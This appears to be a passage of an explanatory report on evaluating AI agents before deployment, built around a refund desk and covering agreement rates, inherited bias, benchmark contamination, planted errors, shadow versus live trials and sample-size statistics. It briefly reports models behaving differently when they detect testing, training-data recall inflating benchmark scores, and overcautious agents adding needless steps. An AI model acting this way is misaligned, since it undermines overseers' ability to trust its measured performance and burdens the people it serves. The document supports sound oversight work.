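The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. According to UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*, a minister said the school had accepted the findings and revised its procedures.

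The high correlation was no evidence against the bias, and a fairer program would have scored worse. Suppose the panel wrongly turned down 60 of the 2,000 applicants and interviewed 60 others in their place. A program that copied the panel perfectly would agree with it on every applicant. A program that interviewed the 60 wrongly rejected applicants instead, and otherwise made the same choices, would differ from the panel on 120 applicants. Its agreement rate would be 94%, so choosing the program with the higher rate would mean choosing the biased one.

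The same can happen without any prejudice. Assume again that the clerks are right on 90% of requests:

| | Agent trained on the clerks' records | Agent working from the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 96% | 86% |
| Shared errors | 9% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% |

These figures are invented, but real comparisons raise the same doubt. In Borovkov and colleagues' replay, the model trained on operators' logs matched about twice as many steps as the best general-purpose model. Much of that gap probably comes from real knowledge of how the company works, but some may come from the operators' habits, good and bad. We can't tell from the match rate how much comes from each.

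#### Remembering the answer

A model's training data may also include the cases a team later uses to test it. OpenAI examined GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs that they had been trained on SWE-bench Verified problems. Each could reproduce the developer's fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

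OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information from the program's release notes that later versions had such a setting. Its fix matched the human standard partly because it used information that a newcomer to the problem wouldn't have.

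Old refund files pose the same risk if the supplier trained the agent on the shop's archive and the shop then tests it on that archive. The shop can avoid this by scoring only requests that arrived after the training data ended, or by running the agent live. Neither method removes habits the agent learned from the archive, because an agent that has learned a wrong rule will apply it to new files too.

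To find those, the shop needs a standard that doesn't come from the same staff. Outcomes, such as a technician's test of the returned goods, are the best kind. An adjudicator from another office is better than the supervisor who taught the clerks. The shop can also give the agent pairs of files that differ only in the customer's name or address, and count how often the decision changes. This test doesn't use the clerks' decisions, so it can expose a bias that the agent and clerks share.

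Comparing refusal rates between groups of customers requires knowing which group each customer belongs to. Lowry and Macpherson report that the commission wanted the application form to include a question about racial origin, and they note the irony that protecting minorities might require applicants to identify themselves. The commission also held that staff who use a selection program are responsible for finding out what it contains. Many staff at St George's did not know what theirs contained, and those who did had not reported the bias. This responsibility is harder to meet with a language model because nobody wrote down its rules, so tests with altered files are more important.

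### When the staff have seen the draft

Once the clerk has read the agent's decision, the clerk's own decision is no longer a separate opinion. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and explained the tendency largely by attention, because people with several tasks look away from the one that seems to need them least. They found the effect in experts as well as novices. Weber and Taneja cite their review to explain why a low correction rate is ambiguous.

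People can also miss errors when no machine is involved. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference where researchers inserted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Even a specialist's careful-looking approval may not mean that anyone confirmed the work was correct.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how trust reduces checking, though with AI reviewers instead of people. One model checked drafts that another had written, some of which contained a deliberately wrong figure. When the reviewing model had been told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer checks per draft. The number of checks mattered a great deal:

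| Figures the reviewer could look up | Wrong drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Each row covers only 25 faulty drafts, and people may respond differently. But the reviewer caught the error whenever it looked at the right figure, so it missed errors because it didn't look. If people behave similarly, they would check an agent with a good reputation less often, which would lower its correction rate and improve its reputation further.

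#### What a light edit means

A clerk may change little in a letter because it reads well, even if it states the wrong amount. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports a study in which authors revised scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability rather than their opinions about AI.

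In the same experiment, edit rates depended on who did the editing. Authors with doctorates made substantially more changes to the AI-written abstracts, which reversed the average effect. If the refund desk moved its letters from senior to junior reviewers, the edit rate might fall with no change in the agent. Reporting edits separately for each reviewer would reveal this.

Code changes may have no recorded reviewer. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, a preview of an index of public coding projects, covers agents' pull requests between 16 July and 14 August 2026. Among 268 merged changes in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (a mark of approval from other users), 54.5% had no human reviewer. People had reviewed 79.5% of GitHub Copilot's changes and 32% of OpenAI Codex's. Some developers may have read the code on their own machines before submitting it, which the public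 record wouldn't show. But a team that treated every unchanged merge as an approval, in the spirit of PagerDuty's measure, would count many changes that possibly nobody had examined.

#### Hiding some of the drafts

The shop can measure the influence of a visible draft by hiding it on a random sample of requests. Suppose clerks who can't see the draft match it on 85% of requests, and clerks who can see it match it on 95%. If d is the share of would-be disagreements in which the clerk goes along with the draft, then:

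d = (visible rate − hidden rate) / (1 − hidden rate)

Here d is 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. The drafts must be hidden at random, because if clerks could choose, they would probably ask to see the draft on difficult requests, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Some of those clerks will have been right to go along with the draft. It may have cited a clause they had forgotten, or proposed a remedy as good as theirs. So a high d shows that the visible rate isn't independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the clerks have stopped thinking.

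In a variation that keeps both kinds of evidence for the same request, the clerk records a decision, then sees the draft and may revise that decision. OpenAI used this order in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, where engineers formed their own judgment of each task before looking at the automated analysis. The clerk has to spend the full time on each request, so the shop would use this method on a sample. An adjudicator could then check whether each revision improved the decision.

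#### Planting errors

To learn whether reviewers are still checking, the shop can slip drafts with known mistakes into the queue and count how many they catch. The system must hold back any planted letter that a clerk approves, so that no customer receives it. The catch rate also helps to interpret the ordinary correction rate:

estimated error rate = share of real drafts corrected for an error / share of planted errors caught

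If clerks correct errors in 3% of ordinary drafts and catch 60% of planted errors, about 5% of drafts contain errors and about 2% of drafts go out with errors uncorrected. If the clerks caught 95% of planted errors, the same 3% correction rate would mean that just over 3% of drafts contain errors. The correction rate should exclude changes made only for taste.

The less the planted errors resemble real ones, the less reliable the estimate is. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

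A refund desk that planted only wrong amounts could therefore get a high catch rate while its clerks overlooked letters without a deadline or a returns address. It should plant several kinds of fault, including missing sentences, and report the catch rate for each. The pooled result also suggests having two different checkers for high-value refunds. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the desk should, because a reviewer who objected to every letter would catch every planted error.

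Clerks should know that some errors are planted, but there should be few enough that people don't change how they work. If one letter in five were a test, reviewers would expect errors and check harder than usual, so the catch rate would apply only to the test period.

### Whether the existing standard is good enough

A supporter of agreement rates can accept all these criticisms and still object that the customers already receive the clerks' decisions, including the mistaken ones. On this view, requiring the agent but not the clerks to be perfect only preserves a system that makes the same mistakes at greater expense.

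Regulators give this argument some support. When no reference standard is available, the FDA lets a manufacturer show that a new test agrees sufficiently with an existing method, provided the manufacturer doesn't report the result as accuracy. The arithmetic also gives it limited support. If an agent agrees with clerks on 94% of cases and the clerks are 90% accurate, the agent's accuracy can be at most 6 points below theirs, and it could be as much as 6 points above. That may be all the shop needs to know for low-stakes, reversible decisions.

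Clerks and an agent with equal accuracy can treat customers differently. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 10% of good claims, roughly at random, and each refused customer writes again and reaches another clerk. Only 1% of good claims would be wrongly refused twice. An agent that also refuses 10% of good claims, but always gives the same answer to the same file, would refuse the same 10% again. Sending second requests to a person would fix this, but the shop could not tell from the agreement rate that it needs to.

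A law, a contract or the shop's own published policy may also set a standard that the staff fall short of, in which case matching the staff is no defence. The program at St George's was no worse than the panel, but the commission still found discrimination, and the editorial warned that a further incident might lead to prosecution under the Race Relations Act.

The argument gets weaker each time the shop uses it. If the shop accepts an agent that is 2 points less accurate than the clerks, and then accepts replacements that are each 2 points less accurate than the last, the fifth agent would be 10 points below the clerks, though each step may have looked reasonable. After promotion, there may be no independent human decisions left to reveal the decline.

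The shop can guard against this by testing every new agent on the same set of files, which clerks decided before they could see any drafts and an adjudicator then checked. Someone has to judge the affected files again each time the policy changes, because a claim that clerks rightly refused under a 14-day limit may be valid after the shop extends the limit to 30 days. Aroyo and Welty list the belief that labels stay valid forever among their myths about human annotation.

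## Whether agreement in shadow predicts performance in action

A shadow run doesn't test how an agent handles a case shaped by its own choices, even if the clerks' decisions are a sound standard and the agent matches nearly all of them. Suppose a missing-parcel claim takes 20 steps. In a step-by-step replay, the agent proposes each step from the file as the clerk left it. If it proposes writing to the wrong courier, it loses one mark, but at the next step it has the right courier's reply because the clerk wrote to the right one. If the agent had been acting, it would have received the wrong courier's reply, or none, and had to carry on from there.

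### How quickly small differences add up

If the agent matches the clerk on a share p of steps, and a mismatch is equally likely at every step, then over a job of T steps:

chance of no departure = p^T

An agent that matches the clerk on 99% of steps has a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps without departing from what the clerk would have done. At 95%, it has a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps. To have a 90% chance over 20 steps, it would need a match rate of about 99.5%.

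Mismatches tend to cluster in difficult cases, so the agent completes more claims without one than it would if they were spread evenly. If half the claims are routine and never cause a mismatch, and the agent matches on 90% of steps in the rest, its average is still 95%, but it completes 56% of claims without a mismatch. The shop can check this by counting the claims in its replay that had no mismatch at any step.

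An agent can depart from the human's steps and still get the right result. It might open the delivery record before the order, which changes nothing, or ask for an unnecessary photograph, which wastes the customer's time but still allows the right refund. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a review of agents that operate websites and apps, cites an agent that completed 12% of tasks when it had to match one recorded path and 36% when it ran on live websites, where other paths also counted.

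Even so, an agent that follows people closely may still fail at the task. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded the paths people took on 794 website tasks and compared two agents' paths with them. The agent that stayed closer to the human paths completed only 38% of the tasks.

What matters is how often the agent goes off course and how well it gets back. Let d be the chance at each step that an agent on course leaves it, and r the chance at each step that an agent off course returns. In a long job:

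share of steps spent off course = d / (d + r)

Let d be the chance that an agent goes off course at any step, and r the chance that it recovers at any step once it is off course. If d is 1% and r is 50%, the agent is off course for about 2% of its steps. If r is only 5%, the figure is 17%. Both agents could have the same agreement rate in a replay, because the clerk's next action always puts the agent back on course. The replay therefore gives a rough idea of d but no information about r.

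### Errors that grow with the square of the task

Researchers have studied this problem in imitation learning, which trains machines to copy an expert's actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained that the learner trains on situations the expert reached, but its own actions determine the situations it will face. They showed that its errors therefore compound, and that their upper limit on how much worse than the expert it can do grows with the square of the task's length.

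The square arises because a longer job gives the agent more chances to go wrong and leaves more steps to spoil after each mistake. For an agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps, the expected number of bad steps is:

| Steps in the job | If the agent recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

When the length of the job doubles, the middle column doubles and the last column roughly quadruples. The last column is a worst case, and most office agents will fall somewhere between the two columns.

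The remedy is to have the expert teach the learner what to do in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell let the learner take over from the expert gradually, over several rounds of practice, and tested this on two video games. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the team adds those answers to the training data and repeats the process. In favourable conditions, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than to the square of that length.

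The refund desk could test this by letting the agent work through 50 old claims on a copy of the system, with a colleague playing the customer, then stopping it at random points and asking a clerk what they would do next. If the agent matches clerks on 97% of steps in an ordinary replay but only 80% from positions it reached itself, the replay has overstated how well it would do alone. The clerk can also mark the positions from which the case could no longer be fixed.

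### Offline scores and driving

Driving is the best-studied example because researchers can score the same software both in shadow and in action. In open-loop or offline evaluation, the software plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far the plan is from the path the human driver took. In closed-loop or online evaluation, the software drives the car, usually in a simulator, and each movement changes the software's next input.

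*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) reports on a range of models trained to steer in a simulated town. Offline error was only weakly correlated with driving quality, and two models with the same error could drive very differently. Small errors in random directions may cause a slight wobble, but a constant pull to one side ends in a crash. Adding images from cameras that faced 30 degrees left and right made the offline scores more informative. These images are closer to what a car would see after drifting off its line, so using them has some of the benefit of asking the expert about situations the learner itself gets into.

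Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two kinds of score could even move in opposite directions. They tested driving software on 1,118 short scenarios built from recorded traffic, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Driving software | Resemblance to the human's path (open loop) | Driving when other cars react (closed loop) |
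|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, trained on human paths | 86 | 54 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which tests several rule-based plans and picks one | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned adjustment to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's own path | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open resembled the human drivers more than any other software in the comparison, although it used only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route and ignored all the other vehicles. Like the refund agent that approves everything, it matched human choices without using important information. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human's and drove safely in it, while PDM-Open chose the human's lane and then veered off the road as its small errors accumulated.

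PDM-Hybrid shows that an agreement score can rise without any improvement in the work. Its learned adjustment changes only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead, but the simulated car's controls use only the first two seconds. The adjustment doubled the resemblance score from 42 to 84 without affecting the driving. A supplier could similarly raise a refund agent's agreement rate by improving a field that nobody uses.

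In a driving simulation, replaying the human driver's recorded path scored 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, but only 80 when they reacted. Similarly, an agent that repeated a clerk's recorded steps could fail if the customer replied differently.

The simulated cars follow IDM themselves, which may give IDM an unfair advantage, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). But IDM still scored 76 against PDM-Open's 50 in Dauner and colleagues' test with recorded traffic, so the choice of simulated drivers doesn't explain the gap.

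Later work mostly supports this. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared offline error with simulated driving for 82 versions of one model. Two measures that had done well in earlier research had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the overall driving score, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A new measure reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on scenes where the model's output varied across repeated runs, each with random parts of the model switched off. In trials with miniature cars, the new measure did best on short, staged scenarios, but a plain error measure tracked the driving score better on longer outdoor routes.

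The refund desk could use this idea by running the agent several times on each file and looking first at the disagreements with human decisions where the agent's own answers vary between runs. The agent is probably most likely to go wrong there when acting alone, though nobody has tested this on office work.

#### When offline scores do predict

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems that had been through both kinds of test. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between distance from the human's path and driving score was −0.36. Systems that stayed closer to the human's path tended to drive better, as expected, but a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 43% of the time if the two were unrelated. Across eight systems, a score that rated each plan on collisions, staying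 on the road, progress and similar criteria had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score. This gives some support for judging an agent's work directly instead of by its resemblance to a person's.

The support is limited. Eight systems is a small sample, and they differed in much more than their scores. Aich and colleagues also found that a score of this kind predicted driving less well than their own measure. One of the eight systems, SafeDrive, ranked third on its plans but fifth on its driving because it was too cautious. Driving slightly slowly makes little difference over the four seconds of a plan, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. A refund agent that asks one more question at every stage than a clerk would could have the same problem. Each question looks reasonable in a shadow run, but the customer may give up before the last one.

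The best evidence that agreement does predict performance comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), its researchers compared models trained with different amounts of computing power. Those trained with more did better both offline and in 30-second simulated drives. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared systems with different designs. But part of the link comes from the definition of failure. A simulated drive failed if it ended in a collision or if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the simulation also partly rewarded resemblance to the human.

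This suggests that agreement is more useful for comparing two versions of the same agent than for choosing between agents from different suppliers. The field still uses closed-loop tests, and *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (October 2026) starts from the premise that accurate offline prediction doesn't ensure reliable driving.

A refund takes far fewer steps than a drive, so errors have fewer chances to compound, and they cannot compound at all if the agent makes a single decision that ends the case. The driving results apply more closely to long customer conversations, investigations and software changes that depend on one another.

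### What a shadow run leaves out

Even on short jobs, acting involves things that a shadow run can't include, the most basic being permission to change records. A dummy payment system accepts every refund, but the live one may reject a refund to an expired card or one above the agent's limit. *Safe Rollout*, GitHub's guide to running automated workflows on its site, therefore separates two stages. In "staged" mode, people preview what the workflow would do. In "shadow evaluation", a term GitHub uses differently from this report, the workflow makes its changes to a copy. GitHub recommends shadow evaluation when a team needs to test permissions, duplicate requests or several changes happening at once.

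Failures that happen halfway through an action don't show up in a shadow run, because the agent doesn't carry the action out. For example, a live agent might pay a refund, lose the connection before the confirmation arrives, and pay again. Or the payment might go through but the letter might not, so the customer writes to complain and a clerk issues a second refund.

A shadow run also can't show how other people and systems would respond to the agent, because they are responding to the clerk. In live work, customers answer the agent's questions, argue with it or misunderstand it. If it is generous about missing parcels, some people may learn to report parcels missing. A warehouse agent may cancel a replacement because the refund agent has closed the order. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of testing, so good conduct in a shadow run may not carry over fully to live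 work.

### The case for limited live action

Supporters of live trials argue that the shop should measure what it wants to know, which is how much better or worse things will go if the agent handles these requests:

effect of the agent = average result when the agent acts − average result when a clerk acts

A shadow run can't supply the first of these averages. To get it, supporters propose letting the agent act in stages that limit the harm it could do, rather than handing it the whole queue.

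The agent starts on a simulated copy of the shop's systems, where the refunds it issues and the letters it sends don't reach real customers. Staff can cause faults on purpose, such as a payment service that times out after paying, and check whether the agent pays twice. Simulated customers can answer its questions.

Next, the agent takes live actions that the shop can undo. The shop might hold the agent's refunds for 24 hours so a clerk can cancel any bad ones. Letters are harder to take back, so the agent could start with short factual messages and send refusals later.

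After that, the agent gets a small random share of requests. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day for refunds of up to £30. A lottery sends one in fifty to the agent before anyone reads the file, so clerks can't give it only the easy ones. The agent handles 20 requests a day and can pay out at most £600. The shop then compares the agent's requests with the clerks' on repeat contacts, complaints, money paid and time taken. Some results will still be missing, since the shop can't test headphones that a refused customer keeps.

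Once the agent handles most of the work, the shop keeps a holdout, a random share of the work that still goes to clerks. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably a bad batch of headphones, but if they rise only in the agent's group, it is probably the agent. The holdout also replaces some of the approval data that stop coming in after promotion.

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that tests on fixed data are cheaper and simpler to run but usually miss many of the responses an agent may have to give. It adds that online evaluation often happens only after deployment. Supporters of staged trials would do some of this evaluation earlier, while the agent still handles little of the work.

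### A live trial at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to such a trial for the refund desk. In August 2024, Alibaba tested a customer service agent on Taobao, its online marketplace. It randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on standard enquiries while handling the rest themselves, and 345 to handle all enquiries without it. The researchers compared the two groups over 14 days before the agent was introduced and 17 days after, covering 680,676 chats.

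On the standard enquiries, chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same problem within seven days. But their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Most of the agent's chats ended up with a worker, and the results depended on how that happened:

| How the agent's chat went | Share of its chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
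|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |

A shadow run could have compared the agent's proposed remedies with the workers'. The steady rate of repeat contacts suggests that they might have mostly matched, in which case the agent would have looked ready for the standard enquiries. But ratings fell because of customers' experience with the agent. Blind judges reading its drafts might have noticed problems of tone, which the researchers suspect explain the low ratings for chats the agent finished alone.

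When the software handed over a customer who was already frustrated, workers replied more slowly and sent fewer messages than in other handovers. The researchers think the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Nobody could have predicted this behavior by reading drafts from a shadow run, because clerks in a shadow run never take over a customer whom the agent has annoyed.

The trial also found that workers who supervised the agent did slightly better on chats it wasn't involved in. Their ratings on those chats rose by 0.09 points, and they switched away from them less often. The researchers could measure this because Alibaba had randomised workers rather than chats. If the same workers had handled both the agent's chats and the comparison chats, this improvement would have raised the comparison group's results and made the agent look worse.

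These results come from one company and a 2024 system, and a newer agent might be more polite. Customers rated only 17% of chats, although the rate was similar in both groups. The rows of the table are weaker evidence than the overall figures because the researchers had to match each type of chat with similar ones from the other group instead of relying on random assignment. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, before the full analysis could have influenced the decision. This left no comparison group for testing whether ratings recovered as customers got used to the agent.

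### Shadow running as a cheap screen

Defenders of shadow running can accept all this and still argue that a shadow run is useful if it catches bad agents before they reach customers, even if it can't predict success. A silent trial, for instance, revealed the kidney-scan model's fault without harming patients. Closed-loop simulation has drawbacks too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues estimate that it takes hours per driving system, with scores that vary by about five points between runs of the same model.

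This is a good reason to run the shadow stage first, but a poor reason to reject agents with a low agreement rate. A team that had kept only driving software with a resemblance score above 80 would have discarded PDM-Closed, which tied for the best driving score, and kept PDM-Open, which drove much worse. The shop should screen for confirmed faults instead. It could reject an agent that often fails to produce an answer, pays the wrong account or skips a required check, and send a sample of the other mismatches to an adjudicator. An agent with an 85% agreement rate should go on to the simulated copy if most of its mismatches turn out to be acceptable alternatives.

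Agreement is more useful for checking a supplier's update to an agent already in use. The Waymo results suggest that a change in agreement between versions of the same agent probably reflects a change in quality. If agreement on a fixed set of files falls from 96% to 90%, the shop should hold back the update until someone has read the new mismatches.

A screen can only clear an agent for the next stage, and for some work, no stage should let the agent act alone on a random share of cases. If the agent could close a customer's account or report someone for fraud, one mistake might do harm that a refund couldn't repair. The shop can still run a live trial of such work, but a clerk should approve each action before it takes effect. The trial will then show how customers respond and whether the systems work together, but it will provide less evidence about the agent's judgment when nobody is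 checking.

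## How many cases are enough, and what about rare failures

A small number of cases is consistent with a wide range of true mistake rates, whether the agent works in shadow, on a copy of the shop's systems or on a small share of live requests. An agent that would disagree with the clerks on 14% of requests in the long run still has about a 5% chance of matching them on all of its first 20, so 20 matches in 20 can't rule out a disagreement rate near 14%.

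### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. If a team always calculated it this way, the true failure rate would exceed the bound at most 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications after endoscopic operations. They credit the rule to Hanley and advise using it for more than 30 patients. Srivastava (2026) gives exact figures in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to authorise AI systems. The bound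 falls below 10% after 29 cases without a failure, below 1% after 299, and below 0.1% after 2,995.

A record with some mistakes needs an interval with two ends. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a method for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, mainly uses the Wilson interval:

[a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here a is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The refund agent matched the clerks in 940 of 1,000 cases, which gives an interval of about 92% to 95%. But it matched only 20 of the clerks' 50 refusals, and the interval for refusals is much wider, about 28% to 54%, because the other 950 requests add no evidence about them.

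The table shows how many refusals the shop would need to confirm its limit of 2 overpayments in every 100 requests that clerks refuse, beside a similar calculation from *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns control software trained by trial and error:

| Failures seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 5%, at 90% confidence (*CORE-RL*) | Refusals needed to show a rate below 2%, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
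| 0 | 45 | 149 |
| 1 | 77 | 236 |
| 2 | 105 | 313 |

Clerks refuse 1 request in 20, so collecting 149 refusals takes about 3,000 requests, and the agent must then make no overpayment at all.

These figures assume independent cases. If a faulty batch of chargers produces 40 nearly identical claims, an agent that gets one right will probably get them all right. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction:

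effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

m is the average number of cases in a group of similar ones, and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. With groups of 25 and ρ at 0.1, 3,000 requests give only about as much information as 880 independent ones. Running the agent five times on one file doesn't produce five independent cases either. Kaur criticises a safety report on Anthropic's Claude 2 model for being unclear about repeated runs. The testers found 4 harmful results among 328 prompts, but they had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

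The value of a clean record also depends on which error rates the shop is trying to tell apart. Suppose the shop thinks an agent's rate of serious mistakes is equally likely to be 1 in 100 requests or 1 in 200. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean requests reduce the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same 520 requests reduce it only to about 44%. Kaur also bases the required evidence on how bad a wrong decision would be. If promoting the worse agent would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the shop needs 915 clean requests for the first comparison and 9,204 for the second.

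Showing that an agent makes fewer rare errors than the staff takes even more cases. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 cases on each side. Few organisations could pay an adjudicator to check that many.

### Checking until the agent passes

A shop that tests an agent repeatedly and promotes it the first time it passes gives a poor agent many chances to be lucky. Suppose the pass mark is 95%, the shop checks windows of 50 requests, and the agent would match the clerks on 93% of requests in the long run. To pass a window it needs at least 48 matches, which it has a 31% chance of getting:

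| Windows checked | Chance of passing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

The windows in Weber and Taneja's promotion rule carry the same risk. The rule also requires a person's authorisation, which gives some protection if that person asks how many windows the agent failed before it passed.

One solution is to set the number of cases and the pass mark in advance and look at the result once. Both numbers depend on which agents the shop wants to tell apart. If it wants to reject an agent at 93% and accept one at 97%, it could check 260 requests and promote the agent if it misses no more than 11. The weaker agent then has about a 4% chance of passing and the stronger one about a 91% chance. If an agent fails, the shop must change it before retesting it, and the retest must use new requests.

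The drawback is that the shop has to finish all 260 requests even when the answer is obvious after 50. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the shop stop earlier. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the stronger agent than the weaker one:

each match adds ln(0.97 / 0.93) = 0.042

each mismatch subtracts ln(0.07 / 0.03) = 0.847

To keep about the same error rates, the shop promotes the agent if the score reaches 2.89 and rejects it if the score falls to −2.25. Each mismatch lowers the score by about as much as 20 matches raise it. An agent that matches every time passes after 69 requests. The test takes about 150 requests on average for an agent that matches 97% of the time and about 100 for one that matches 93% of the time. In Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered five models and three kinds of task, Wald's method cut the number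 of trials by 78%.

Wald's test requires the shop to set its stopping rule in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the shop stops. Many of them work like a bet. For example, a gambler could bet that the agent's mismatch rate is below 5%, with money that grows by 2.5% after each match and shrinks by 47.5% after each mismatch. If the rate is exactly 5%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.95 × 2.5% equals 0.05 × 47.5%. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is then at most 1 in 20, however often the shop checks. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains this guarantee in terms of e-values, which measure evidence as the gambler's money does.

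With these stakes, an agent needs 122 matches in a row to reach twentyfold, compared with 59 in a single planned test. In exchange, a manager can check the result every morning and stop at any time. That suits a refund desk, where people will look at the dashboard daily regardless of the plan.

### What the mistakes cost

An agreement rate counts a £5 mistake and a £5,000 mistake equally. Srivastava separates the expected loss from an error into three factors:

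expected loss = chance of the error × chance that it does harm × average cost of the harm

The shop works this out for each kind of error and adds the results. The refund agent and the cautious agent both agreed with the clerks on 94% of 1,000 requests. Suppose an adjudicator found the clerks right in every disagreement. The costs below are invented. The shop recovers 5% of overpayments, which average £100. Half of the wrongly refused customers complain, and each complaint costs £10 in staff time.

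| | Refund agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments | 30 | 0 |
| Loss from overpayments (× 0.95 × £100) | £2,850 | £0 |
| Wrongful refusals | 30 | 60 |
| Loss from wrongful refusals (× 0.5 × £10) | £150 | £300 |
| Total loss | £3,000 | £300 |

One agent costs the shop ten times as much as the other at the same agreement rate. That comparison leaves out the customers who were wrongly refused and gave up. If each of them loses £100 and the shop counts that, the totals become £4,500 and £3,300, so the cautious agent is still cheaper, but by much less. An organisation should decide whose losses to count before it sees how that choice affects the comparison.

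The second factor is lower while a clerk still approves every payment. If the clerk catches 80% of the overpayments, the refund agent's loss from them falls from £2,850 to £570. The shop has to measure the share the clerk actually catches, for example by planting errors.

Averages can still hide the worst cases. If an agent pays out £50,000 by mistake once in every 100,000 requests, the expected loss is £500 per 1,000 requests, more than all the cautious agent's other mistakes combined. A run of 1,000 requests would miss this fault 99% of the time. Srivastava therefore recommends a separate estimate of stressed loss, which is what the organisation would lose in a specified severe but plausible scenario. For the refund desk, the scenario might be the agent approving every request from Friday evening to Monday morning. The shop can then decide whether it could survive that loss without estimating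 how likely the scenario is.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives an invented example of the same danger in a software update. A new release raises an agent's accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes it break a compliance rule 4% more often, for instance by leaking personal data. Anyone looking only at the combined score would approve the release.

### Looking for rare failures

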